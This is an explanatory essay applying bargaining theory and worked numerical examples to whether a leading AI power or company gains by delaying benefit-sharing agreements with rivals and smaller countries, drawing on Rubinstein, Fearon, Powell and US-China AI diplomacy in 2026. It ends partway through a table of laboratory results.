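# Delaying AI Benefit-Sharing Agreements While a Capability Lead Grows

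## The parties, the agreement and what each gets without it

An AI benefit-sharing agreement is a deal that gives others access to AI systems, or to the income and other gains those systems produce. The leader is the country or company ahead in AI capability, and the follower is the party behind, which bargains for a share. Both can do better with a deal than without one. The leader may gain customers, support for its safety rules and a competitor with less reason to cut corners. The follower gets technology or money sooner than it could produce them alone.

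How they divide those gains depends on what each would have without an agreement, and in AI this changes over time. The capability lead, which is how far ahead the leader is in months or in what its systems can do, may be wider next year. A leader that expects this also expects a stronger bargaining position, which gives it a reason to keep talking but put off signing, and the follower can anticipate this.

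### What an agreement can contain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest survey of the options. The paper defines benefit sharing as any effort to help people in other countries gain access, or earlier access, to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. This definition covers both pure charity and hard bargains in which the leader wants something in return.

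A leader can share the inputs to AI development: computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool computing power, much as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise time on cloud servers. A leader can also share access to finished systems by offering ordinary applications, providing an interface that lets other software use a model running on the developer's machines, or publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. It can also share money, for example through larger foreign-aid budgets or a global fund that holds shares in AI companies. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

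In negotiations, it matters a lot what the follower would keep if relations broke down. The provider can cut off access to cloud computing and hosted models, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Chips in the follower's own data centre would keep running, and its engineers would keep what they had learned. A leader that cares about its position in later rounds should therefore prefer to offer hosted access, and a follower with the same concern should ask for chips and know-how.

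Dennis and colleagues list three motives for sharing. The two they describe as altruistic are economic growth and development in poorer countries, and technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, and stalling arises mainly from this motive, since a donor moved by poverty has little reason to hold out for better terms. A leading state might offer access in return for adherence to safety standards, as the "Atoms for Peace" programme did for nuclear technology. It might share defensive cyber tools because attacks spread across borders, or offer benefits in return for help enforcing its export controls. It might also hope to make a race less intense by reducing the harm of coming second.

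### A rival power and a country without frontier AI

A rival power has advanced AI developers of its own, so it can try to catch up with the leader. It can also obstruct the leader, by means ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage. China is the obvious example when the United States leads. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Salib assumes that a rival cares about its rank as well as its income, in which case even a generous payment may not be enough to secure its agreement.

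Dennis and colleagues consider sharing between competitors. In their scenario, the United States gains an extremely dominant position and then offers restricted, conditional sharing to reassure other states that their basic economic and security interests will survive. They expect this to be politically harder, and riskier for security, than sharing with anyone else. Because the sharing comes after the lead is won, a rival that hears of such a plan today has to decide whether a dominant power would still want to honour it. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

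A country without frontier AI can sign, buy what the market offers, or turn to a different supplier, but it can't race the leader or interfere with it. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe such countries as caught between American and Chinese suppliers, and they expect current approaches to sharing to concentrate power further. But they see some leverage. India is the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might demand access to frontier systems and the means to build its own. Competition between leaders also helps. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A leader that delays an agreement with such a country risks losing a customer or an ally, while delaying one with a rival risks a faster race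 or an attempt to stop the leader.

The two are not perfectly distinct, because a few countries can interfere without competing. The Netherlands, for example, has no AI developer to match the American or Chinese ones, but it is home to ASML, which controls the supply of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips.

### Fallback, surplus and discount factor in the sale of a house

Bargaining theory has exact terms for all this, which a house sale can illustrate. In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, which is what a deal produces beyond the sum of what the parties have without it. If both are equally patient, they will probably split it evenly, at a price of £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for somewhere to live and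 Aruna is in no hurry, the price could go as high as £69,000.

If we extend Muthoo's story by adding a tenant, Aruna lets the house for £250 a month, payable in advance, until it is sold. This rent is her fallback, which is what she receives for as long as there is no deal. Mohan's fallback is zero. If a pound next month is worth 99.5p to each of them today, their discount factor, δ, is 0.995. The discount factor is the value today of one unit received next period. Letting the house for ever is then worth 250 ÷ (1 − 0.995), or £50,000, which explains Aruna's minimum price.

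But tenants' offers are improving, and from next month she can get £260 permanently. Suppose she and Mohan always split the surplus evenly and calculate it from the rent on the day they sign.

| | Sale today | Sale next month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent if there is no sale | £250 | £260 |
| Value to Aruna of keeping the house | £50,000 | £52,000 |
| Surplus | £20,000 | £18,000 |
| Price | £60,000 | £61,000 |
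| Mohan's gain | £10,000 | £9,000 |

If Aruna waits, she collects £250 in rent and then gets £61,000 a month late, which together are worth 250 + 0.995 × 61,000 = £60,945 today. That is £945 more than if she sold at once. Mohan gets £9,000 a month late, which is worth £8,955 today, so he is £1,045 worse off. Putting off a deal to get better terms later is called strategic delay, or stalling. Here it moves £945 from Mohan to Aruna and destroys another £100, because the person who values the house most gets it a month late.

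Because waiting loses that £100, any price today between £60,945 and £61,045 is better for both of them than waiting. If Mohan knows about the new rent and accounts for it, an even split today gives a price of £60,995. Muthoo describes a similar effect when the housing market might suddenly pick up. If it did, Aruna would make £3,000 elsewhere and Mohan £7,000, and that possibility alone narrows the range of acceptable prices today from £50,000–£70,000 to £53,000–£63,000. So a rising fallback does not cause delay without some further obstacle, such as a price that ignores the expected rise or a follower that does not believe in it. A house buyer can pay for the expected rise in one sum at the sale, but an AI agreement would run for years, and much of what the parties exchange would be promises.

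*Inside Options*, a textbook chapter by Muthoo (1999), separates two alternatives that are often confused: what a seller receives during a temporary disagreement (her inside option, called the fallback here) and what she gets by ending the talks for good (her outside option). If the house yields her a benefit at rate g and her discount rate is r, a disagreement of length Δ is worth g[1 − exp(−rΔ)]/r to her, where exp(−rΔ) is the discount factor for a wait of that length. When Aruna's rent rises, her inside option improves, and the price rises by about 50p for every extra pound that keeping the house is worth. A firm offer from another buyer is an outside option. An offer of £59,000 doesn't change the price, because Mohan is already paying £60,000 and knows she would not take it, but an offer of £63,000 forces him to match it.

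Economists also use "strategic delay" in another sense. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry study bargainers who know something the other side does not and delay to signal their strength. Aruna would wait because time improves her position, even if her rent were public knowledge and she had nothing to signal.

In AI, the leader's fallback is the income and influence that its systems bring while no agreement exists. The follower's fallback is whatever its own developers can build, plus what it can buy or download, which may be a lot. Dennis and colleagues note that by the start of 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and they take seriously the possibility that markets will spread AI so well that sharing schemes become redundant. The follower's fallback would then be high and the surplus from an agreement small. They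 also describe a case in which a leading state restricts trade in technology that would otherwise have spread, then offers to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Such restrictions lower the follower's fallback, and if the surplus is split evenly, the leader gains as much from taking a pound off that fallback as from adding a pound to its own.

A monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.995 comes to about 0.94 over a year, and few governments are as patient as Aruna. An election, a cash shortage, or the chance that talks collapse or a third party interferes makes a later deal worth less today. Muthoo gives the example of two firms that haggle over the returns from a new technology until an outsider discovers a better one, leaving them nothing to divide. A country that delays a deal while it leads in AI could face the same risk.

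### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China are not negotiating a treaty to divide the gains from AI. The dialogue they set up in September 2026 exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two sides should keep to comparing methods for testing and controlling models and should not trade concessions, such as more powerful chips in exchange for Chinese limits on open models.

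The real cases involve issues related to benefit sharing rather than benefit sharing itself. Some concern risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Others concern access. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the American company Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that wanted to use Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding unknown software flaws. The United States also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

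In the disputes over models and chips, a leader decides how much of the technology a follower may have, so these disputes show something about how each side values the lead. None of them involves an offer to split the gains that one side could accept today or turn down in the hope of a better one next year. The evidence on stalling over AI benefits is therefore partly indirect, and much of the analysis relies on bargaining theory.

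The theory has to explain when the party whose fallback is improving gains by stalling, and what the other party does when it expects the stalling. Mohan could only raise his offer or look for another house. A rival power has more choices, and some of them could harm the leader more than the delay would help it.

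## Calculating whether the leader gains by waiting

Aruna gained £945 by delaying her sale, but only because Mohan's price didn't reflect the rent she was about to receive. The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement, except that the leader has to compare several years of income instead of one price.

### A deal that lasts two years

Suppose a benefit-sharing agreement would produce 100 units of value a year for two years, counting income, access and influence. Without an agreement, each side gets a fallback. The leader's rises from 40 in year 1 to 66 in year 2 because its systems improve, and the follower's falls from 30 to 20 because the leader's products take some of its customers. With an agreement, the two sides split the surplus equally, so each gets its fallback plus half of what is left of the 100 after both fallbacks are subtracted.

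| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's fallback | 40 | 66 |
| Follower's fallback | 30 | 20 |
| Surplus | 30 | 14 |
| Leader's share | 55 | 73 |
| Follower's share | 45 | 27 |

We assume for now that neither side discounts the future. If they agree today on a fixed split, which they calculate once from today's fallbacks and keep for the life of the deal, the leader gets 55 twice. If the leader stalls for a year instead, it gets its fallback of 40 and then a share of 73. If they agree today on a stepped split, which changes on agreed dates to match the expected changes in the fallbacks, the leader gets 55 and then 73.

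| | Leader's total | Follower's total | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding fixed split | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Stalling for one year | 113 | 57 | 170 |
| Stepped split | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The leader gets 3 more by stalling than under the fixed split, and the follower gets 33 less. The difference of 30 is the surplus from year 1, which nobody receives. But the stepped split gives each of them 15 more than stalling does. A follower who sees the growth coming can therefore offer terms that the leader prefers to waiting, and still get more than it would if the leader stalled. As in the house sale, the rising fallback causes delay only if the offer doesn't account for it.

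*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI treaties that chips would help enforce, contains a similar result. It treats the decision to join a treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. The leader prefers to race if it is likely enough to win, values winning highly enough and sees little risk of catastrophe. But for plausible values of the prize and the risk, even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better by joining. If an equal treaty is not enough to persuade the leader to join, the laggard can add concessions until it is.

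### A general test for waiting

Most governments and companies prefer income now to income later, so the full comparison needs the discount factor, δ. If the leader signs a two-year fixed split now, it gets today's share in both years, which is worth (1 + δ) × today's share. If it waits, it gets today's fallback and then the later share, which is worth today's fallback + δ × the later share. Waiting is better when

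δ × (later share − today's share) > today's share − today's fallback.

The left side is what the leader gains next year by having waited, and the right side is what it gives up this year. In the example, the leader gains by waiting if 18δ > 15, which requires a δ above 0.83, or a discount rate below 20% a year. A leader as patient as Aruna, with an annual δ of 0.94, gains only about 2 by waiting.

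The result depends heavily on how long the deal lasts. By waiting, the leader gives up 15 once and gains 18 in every later year of the deal. If the deal would last forever and the fallbacks stayed at their year-2 levels, the leader would gain by waiting when 18δ/(1 − δ) > 15, or when δ is above 0.45. Most of the fall in this threshold comes early, from 0.83 for a two-year deal to 0.54 for a three-year deal. With a δ of 0.94, waiting before a permanent deal is worth 267 to the leader. A leader should therefore worry much more about a fixed split in a permanent treaty than in a two-year contract.

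An equal split makes the calculation quicker. The leader's share is always 50 plus half the gap between the two fallbacks, and by waiting it gives up half of today's surplus. The halves cancel, so the leader gains by stalling before a two-year deal when δ times the widening of the gap is more than today's surplus. Here the gap widens by 36, from 10 to 46, and the surplus is 30.

Of that 36, the leader's progress accounts for 26 and the follower's decline for 10. If the follower could keep its fallback at 30, perhaps by using open models or a second supplier, the gap would widen by only 26. The leader would then get 108 by stalling, less than the 110 it could have had by signing, however patient it was. So a follower can sometimes remove the leader's reason to stall without improving its offer.

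The leader can also be wrong about its own growth. Suppose the fallbacks either change as expected or stay where they are. With a δ of 0.94, the leader must be at least 89% sure of the growth to gain by stalling in the two-year case. It can tolerate a larger risk that the talks collapse, up to about 29% if the growth is certain, because it would still have its fallback of 66 in year 2. For a permanent deal, the leader needs to be only about 5% sure of the growth, because the gain recurs every year.

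An equal split is an assumption. The more patient side usually gets more of the surplus, as Muthoo's example of house buyers illustrates. Stalling is less attractive to a strong leader because it gives up more by waiting. If it can already take more than about 54% of the surplus, it does better to sign the two-year fixed split than to wait a year.

### Why well-informed bargainers should agree at once

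Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining over time in 1982, and its main result is that two rational, fully informed parties agree immediately. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) give the model and a proof in *Modeling Bargaining*. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or rejects. After a rejection, one period passes and player 2 makes a proposal. They can alternate like this forever. Each period of delay multiplies a player's payoff by that player's discount factor, δ₁ or δ₂.

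Whoever proposes has to offer the other player only what the other could get by rejecting and waiting to propose next time. Say that player 1 keeps x when it proposes, and player 2 keeps y. Then 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, and the solution is

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.94, player 1 keeps 51.5% of the pie and player 2 accepts the rest. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy at any point in the game. They do this by showing that the best and worst payoffs a player could get in any such equilibrium are equal. The players' payoffs also add up to the whole pie at today's value, so they must have agreed without delay.

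The small advantage of going first disappears as the players make offers more quickly. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies one version of the game in which the players are impatient and another in which they fear that talks will break down. As those pressures become negligible, both versions approach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. When the sides are dividing money and value each unit equally, this solution splits the surplus equally, as in the two-year example.

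Rubinstein's reasoning also leads to the stepped split. Both sides know that if there is still no deal in year 2, they will settle on 73/27, so waiting would bring them totals of 113 and 57. Signing in year 1 saves the 30 lost by waiting, and dividing that saving equally gives totals of 128 and 72. This split already accounts for the leader's growth, so the leader gains nothing by waiting.

A party that gains while talks continue may still be unable to delay agreement for long. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, modeled two parties negotiating how to share a resource that one of them keeps using during the talks. That party gains from every period of talks and the other loses. If the losing party can opt out, they agree either immediately or one period later, on terms close to what the losing party could get by leaving. The one-period delay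 occurs only when the losing party makes the first offer and its losses from waiting are not large enough compared with the other's gains. Prompt agreement is harder to reach here than in the AI example, in which the leader earns less during the talks (40) than under a deal (55). But Kraus and Wilkenfeld assume full information and enforced commitments, and rival governments may have neither.

The assumption that each side knows the other's fallback is the weaker of the two when much of a leader's progress is secret. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) covers the case in which each side knows only its own fallback, although both know that a deal would be better than none. If they are dividing a fixed sum, no procedure can guarantee a deal and also make the payoffs depend on the fallbacks, because either side can claim to have a better fallback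 than it does. A follower who hears that the leader will soon have 66 may keep offering 55/45 because it can't check the claim. The leader does better by waiting a year than by accepting this offer, and waiting also gives it a chance to prove its claim.

Rubinstein's players do nothing between offers, but an AI leader and follower decide every month how much to invest and what exports to restrict, and these choices partly determine what each gets without an agreement. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* allows for this by having the parties play a separate game whenever they fail to agree. If the parties are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, some with long delays, even though everyone is rational and fully informed. Rubinstein's prediction of immediate agreement is therefore less reliable for AI than for a house sale.

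The total to be divided may also change. Merlo and Wilson (1995), in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, model bargaining over a cake whose size varies randomly over time. In the two-year example, signing early does not reduce what the parties can divide later. If it reduced that amount by more than 30, perhaps because it committed them to sharing a technology that was about to become obsolete, both could prefer to wait, and the leader would not be stalling at the follower's expense.

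People may also refuse terms that the theory predicts they will accept. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that in experiments where one person makes a single final offer, theory predicts that the proposer will take everything, but many of the results are close to 50/50 or 67/33. Some people care about fairness, and some reject insulting offers. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, but a leader that stalls is counting on the follower to accept 27 out of 100 after a year's wait. If the follower refuses, the leader ends up with 40 + 66 = 106, less than it would have had from the fixed split.

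### Signing now and reopening the deal later

So far the leader has been bound by a fixed split once it signs. Suppose instead that it can back out. It signs today and takes 55 in year 1. In year 2 it is due another 55 but could get 66 by leaving, so it threatens to leave unless the follower agrees to new terms. The threat is credible, and the follower would get only 20 if the leader left. They split the new surplus of 14 equally, which gives the leader 73. Its total is 128, the same as under the stepped split and 15 more than it would get by stalling.

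This calculation assumes that talks continue while each side relies on its fallback. If leaving ended the relationship, the 66 would be an outside option in Muthoo's sense, and the follower would only have to match it. The leader's total would then be 121, still more than 113.

Anyone who advises a leader to stall should therefore explain why the leader cannot sign now and renegotiate later. The leader may expect the deal to bind it, for instance by requiring several years of payments in advance. The deal may slow the leader's growth by limiting how much the leader can train its systems or by sending scarce chips abroad. Or the leader may have to pay a penalty or lose other partners' trust if it breaks the deal.

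In the example, each of these matters only if it reduces what the leader could get by leaving in year 2 from 66 to less than 55. The leader could still credibly threaten to leave if a limit on training left it with a fallback of 60, or if the penalty was 5. If the limit reduced the fallback to 50, or the penalty was 15, the threat would not be credible. The leader would then get only 110, which is 3 less than it would get by stalling.

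The leader may also worry that sharing know-how will improve the follower's fallback in later rounds of negotiation. This is a weaker reason to delay than it seems, because the same deal signed a year later would transfer the same know-how.

### Holding out over a deal that will last

If stalling makes most sense when a deal will bind, the most enforceable agreements may be the hardest to conclude. Fearon (1998) developed this argument about treaties in general in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Political scientists had argued that governments cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because they then have more to lose from retaliation if they cheat. Fearon accepts this, but points out that governments first have to choose among possible deals. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more they gain by getting the version they prefer.

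Fearon's model has a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two deals. A deal is worth z a year to state 1 and 1 − z to state 2. State 1 prefers the deal where z = x, and state 2 prefers the one where z = y, with x greater than y. The states bargain through a war of attrition, in which each decides how long to hold out and the first to give in accepts the deal the other prefers. Until then, state 1 loses c₁ a year and state 2 loses c₂ a year because they aren't cooperating.

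The enforcement phase is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state gains in the short run by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A cheater gets a higher payoff, a, until the other state notices, which takes a time Δ. After that, neither ever cooperates again. If r is the annual discount rate, state 1 will keep to the deal as long as

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁) / (a − z)],

and the condition for state 2 is the same with c₂ and 1 − z. States therefore keep agreements more readily if they are patient, if they can detect cheating quickly, and if a breakdown would hurt them. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose.

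When both deals are enforceable, the difference between them is worth (x − y)/r to the winner. An extra 18 a year, for example, is worth 150 today at a discount rate of 12% and 300 at 6%. Patience also makes it cheaper to hold out, because a deal tomorrow is worth almost as much as one today. Fearon shows that in any equilibrium with a chance of delay, if the states don't settle at once, the expected time until they agree is

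(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)].

In Fearon's illustration, winning is 20% better than conceding and the states discount the future by 10% a year. They then agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. With a 5% discount rate, the formula gives an average delay of two years. Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. In the earlier two-year example, a permanent deal also tempted leaders to wait even if they were far less patient than those tempted by a two-year deal.

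In Fearon's model, however, neither state's fallback changes, and both states delay because each hopes the other will concede first. An AI leader could delay for this reason as well as because it expects its lead to grow, and the follower could hold out too.

Fearon acknowledges that limiting the states to two possible deals is a strong restriction. If they could propose any division and knew each other's position, they would normally agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Fearon replies that a government may have to build a new consensus at home before it can change its offer, and that states are often unsure how much a delay harms the other side. In a version where each state knows only how much delay harms itself, the average delay is about 1.1/r, where r is the discount rate, or eleven years at a rate of 10%. States that are harmed less hold out longer, which shows the other side that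 they can. Money and computing time are easy to divide, so the restriction fits disputes over them poorly. It fits better where the choice is yes or no, such as whether to release a model's weights.

Trade talks provide some evidence of holding out. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

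The closest parallel to an AI leader is the United States in the 1950s. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power without major concessions in return. Dulles therefore expected the follower's fallback to worsen. Fearon reads the memo as a case of holding out from strength, although the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. A separate obstacle was that neither side could reliably check the other's weapons. Dulles was also far too optimistic about timing, since the Soviet Union kept up the arms race for another three decades.

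A state that holds out against several others risks being left out of a deal among them. In the talks that led to the Single European Act, France and Germany threatened to form their own free-trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon notes that this risk works much like a higher discount rate, so a leader has more to lose by stalling a country that can turn to a second supplier than by stalling a rival power that bargains alone.

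In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that nobody can enforce, because they may as well hold out forever or sign without intending to comply. The only punishment in the model is to stop cooperating, which would not deter a growing leader. In year 2 of the example, the leader would get 66 if cooperation ended, compared with 55 under the fixed split. Fearon notes that shifts in power can make retaliation ineffective more generally. A leader that stalls for fear of being tied down must therefore expect something stronger than the follower's withdrawal to hold it to the deal. If nothing stronger exists, the leader can safely sign, but the follower has reason to doubt its promises. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, links large, rapid shifts in power to the breakdown of bargaining and to war.

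## Checking whether a promise to share later can be believed

A leader that expects to grow can try to keep the follower patient by promising to share generously once its AI is worth more, if the follower accepts modest terms now. Dennis and colleagues' scenario of a dominant United States depends on such a promise. Even if the leader is sincere, the follower has to ask whether the leader will still have a reason to share when the time comes, and whether the follower could get more by acting now.

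In the two-year example, the stepped split gives the follower 45 in year 1 and 27 in year 2, or 72 in total. Suppose the follower also controls a machine the leader needs. By withholding it in year 1, the follower could force terms worth 80 to it over the two years, but the disruption would cut the total from 200 to 170 and leave the leader with 90. If the leader agreed to give the follower 80 without a disruption, it would keep 120. The leader could promise 45 in year 1 and 35 in year 2, but it would do better to break that promise in year 2, because paying 35 would leave it with 65 and walking away would give it 66. The follower therefore can't count on more than 34 in year 2, and it will get 27 if they split that year's surplus equally.

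The leader can avoid this problem by sharing earlier. An offer of 53 in year 1 and 27 in year 2 also comes to 80, and the follower doesn't have to trust anyone for the 53. But if the leader can't hand over more than 45 in year 1, perhaps because its legislature would refuse, the follower can count on 45 + 34 = 79 at most. It then withholds the machine, even though an enforceable promise of 36 in year 2 would have left both sides better off.

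An adviser can check a promise to share later by comparing two amounts. The first is what the follower could secure by acting now. The second is the most the leader can hand over now plus the most the follower could still expect to receive once the leader is stronger.

### Why a sincere leader may break its promise

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave the standard account of this commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a rising state (the leader here) proposes how to divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and a declining state (the follower) accepts or goes to war. The leader would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and a higher probability, p₂, in every later period. The winner takes the whole benefit from then on, and war reduces the follower's payoff by a one-time amount c.

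From the second period, the leader demands p₂ + c(1 − δ), which leaves the follower just willing to accept. The follower knows this in the first period, when its chances in a war are still good. Even if the leader gives it the entire benefit in that period, the follower does better by fighting when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose that the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, δ is 0.9 and a war costs each side 1. All present and future benefits are then worth 10 today. The follower can expect 4 from fighting at once, but at most 1.9 from accepting the leader's offer. Both sides would prefer an even split that lasted forever to war, since each would get 5. But nothing would stop the leader from threatening to fight in order to get 90% of the benefit from the second period on.

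In this model, the follower fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", not a later attack by the leader. The two sides understand each other, and neither is eager to fight. The follower has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, the leader would gain nothing from its greater strength, and the follower would have no reason to fight in the first period.

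Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon argues that this promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy that Austria would have had to accept, so Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its original intentions. Fearon does not treat this as the whole cause of the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

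### How fast power must shift before bargaining fails

Agreement is sometimes possible even when the leader's advantage is growing. Powell (2006) derived a condition under which no believable offer is large enough to secure agreement. As before, the parties divide a benefit worth 1 in each period and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power, such as war, to secure a share, but doing so destroys part of the benefit. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and to political parties that write their policies into rigid rules before they lose office.

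The condition uses these symbols:

- B is today's value of all present and future benefits. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), B is 20 if δ is 0.95.
- M₁(t) is what the leader can secure for itself by using its power in period t, counting all the benefits it would receive from then on.
- M₂(t) is the same amount for the follower.
- M₁(t+1) is what the leader will be able to secure one period later, when it is stronger.

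To stop the follower from using its power now, the leader must offer it at least M₂(t). The most the leader can hand over today is the whole of today's benefit, which is 1. From the next period onward the leader will accept no less than M₁(t+1), so the follower can count on B − M₁(t+1) at most, which is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)] today. Bargaining therefore fails if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Today's benefit plus the discounted value of all later ones is B, so 1 + δB = B. Replacing 1 + δB with B and rearranging gives

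δM₁(t+1) > B − M₂(t).

Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. The shift in power is measured by how much more the leader will be able to secure next period. The surplus is what the parties would lose by using their power instead of agreeing.

For a war, let p be the leader's chance of winning today, Δ the rise in that chance by the next period, and d the share of all benefits that fighting destroys. The leader can then secure p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) today and (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) in the next period, and the follower can secure (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) today. Putting these into the condition and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

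(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

As the parties become very patient, δ approaches 1 and this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% and fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, so that p = 0.5, Δ = 0.3 and d = 0.2. The condition becomes 0.8(0.8δ − 0.5) > 0.2, which holds when δ is above 0.9375. With a δ of 0.95, the follower can secure 8 by fighting now. The leader can offer it at most 1 today and a future worth 0.95 × (20 − 12.8) = 6.84, for a total of 7.84. This is 0.16 too little, so they fight and destroy benefits worth 4. With a δ of 0.9, the follower can secure 4 by fighting and the leader can offer 4.24, so they can agree.

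The destructiveness of fighting makes a large difference. For very patient parties, Δ has to be above d/(1 − d):

| Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Rise needed in the leader's chance of winning (Δ) | For a leader that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.053 | to above 55% |
| 0.2 | more than 0.25 | to above 75% |
| 0.5 | more than 1 | impossible |

If fighting destroys half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to meet the condition, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. If the leader starts with a 50% chance of winning, the condition can't be met once fighting destroys a third or more. A follower that can use its power without destroying much is therefore more likely to reject a leader's promises than one whose only option is a ruinous war.

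This result holds only if fighting does lasting damage. In Fearon's 1995 model the damage happens once, so it matters little to very patient parties, and almost any rise in the leader's power is enough to cause war. An adviser should therefore ask whether a confrontation over AI would cause a single loss, such as the repair bill after a cyberattack, or reduce the gains for years by ending trade.

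A slower rise in strength gives the leader more time to share the benefit. Suppose the leader's chance of winning still rises from 50% to 80%, but only after three years instead of one. The leader can then give the follower the whole benefit for three years before the leader becomes strong enough to stop. With an annual δ of 0.95, the follower can receive up to 9.03, which is more than the 8 it can secure by fighting. The δ above which no offer is enough rises from 0.9375 to about 0.979.

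Bargaining usually breaks down when Powell's condition holds, but it can also break down when the condition does not hold, because the condition generously assumes that the follower receives all of the later surplus. For example, the condition does not hold if the leader's chance rises only from 50% to 60%, with δ at 0.95 and d at 0.2. But if the leader will take all the later surplus, the follower can count on only 1 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 7.08 by waiting, so it does better to fight for 8. If they will split the later surplus equally, the follower can count on 8.98 and has no reason to fight. A leader known for driving the hardest possible bargain can therefore cause a breakdown even if its chance rises much more slowly than the condition requires.

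Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, adds that fighting is more likely when today's benefits are small, because the leader then has less to hand over. This could be a serious problem in AI if most of the gains are still to come. Powell notes that access to capital markets or third-party aid would help, since the leader could then offer more than today's benefits.

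In the same chapter, Powell doubts that shifts large enough to meet the condition are common. Each side chooses how much to spend on military or other power, so a party that expects to fall behind can offset part of the shift by spending more. In AI, a follower could invest more in its own systems, which is also expensive but may not lead to a fight.

### What people do in the laboratory

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested Fearon's model with 72 students playing in anonymous pairs. One player proposed how to divide a resource worth one point per period, and the other could accept or choose a lottery for control of the whole resource. If the second player chose the lottery, each player lost 0.2 points. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance after that. A computer decided at random whether each pair would continue to another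 period. The chance of continuing, which served as the discount factor, was 70% for half the students and 30% for the other half.

Fearon's inequality holds when the chance of continuing is 70%, so the second player should reject every first offer. At 30% it does not hold, so the proposer should offer 0.73 and the second player should accept. Tingley ran the experiment twice with each group of students and paid them a dollar a point for one of the two rounds.

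| First-period offers rejected | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first round | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second round | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second round | 61% | 35% |

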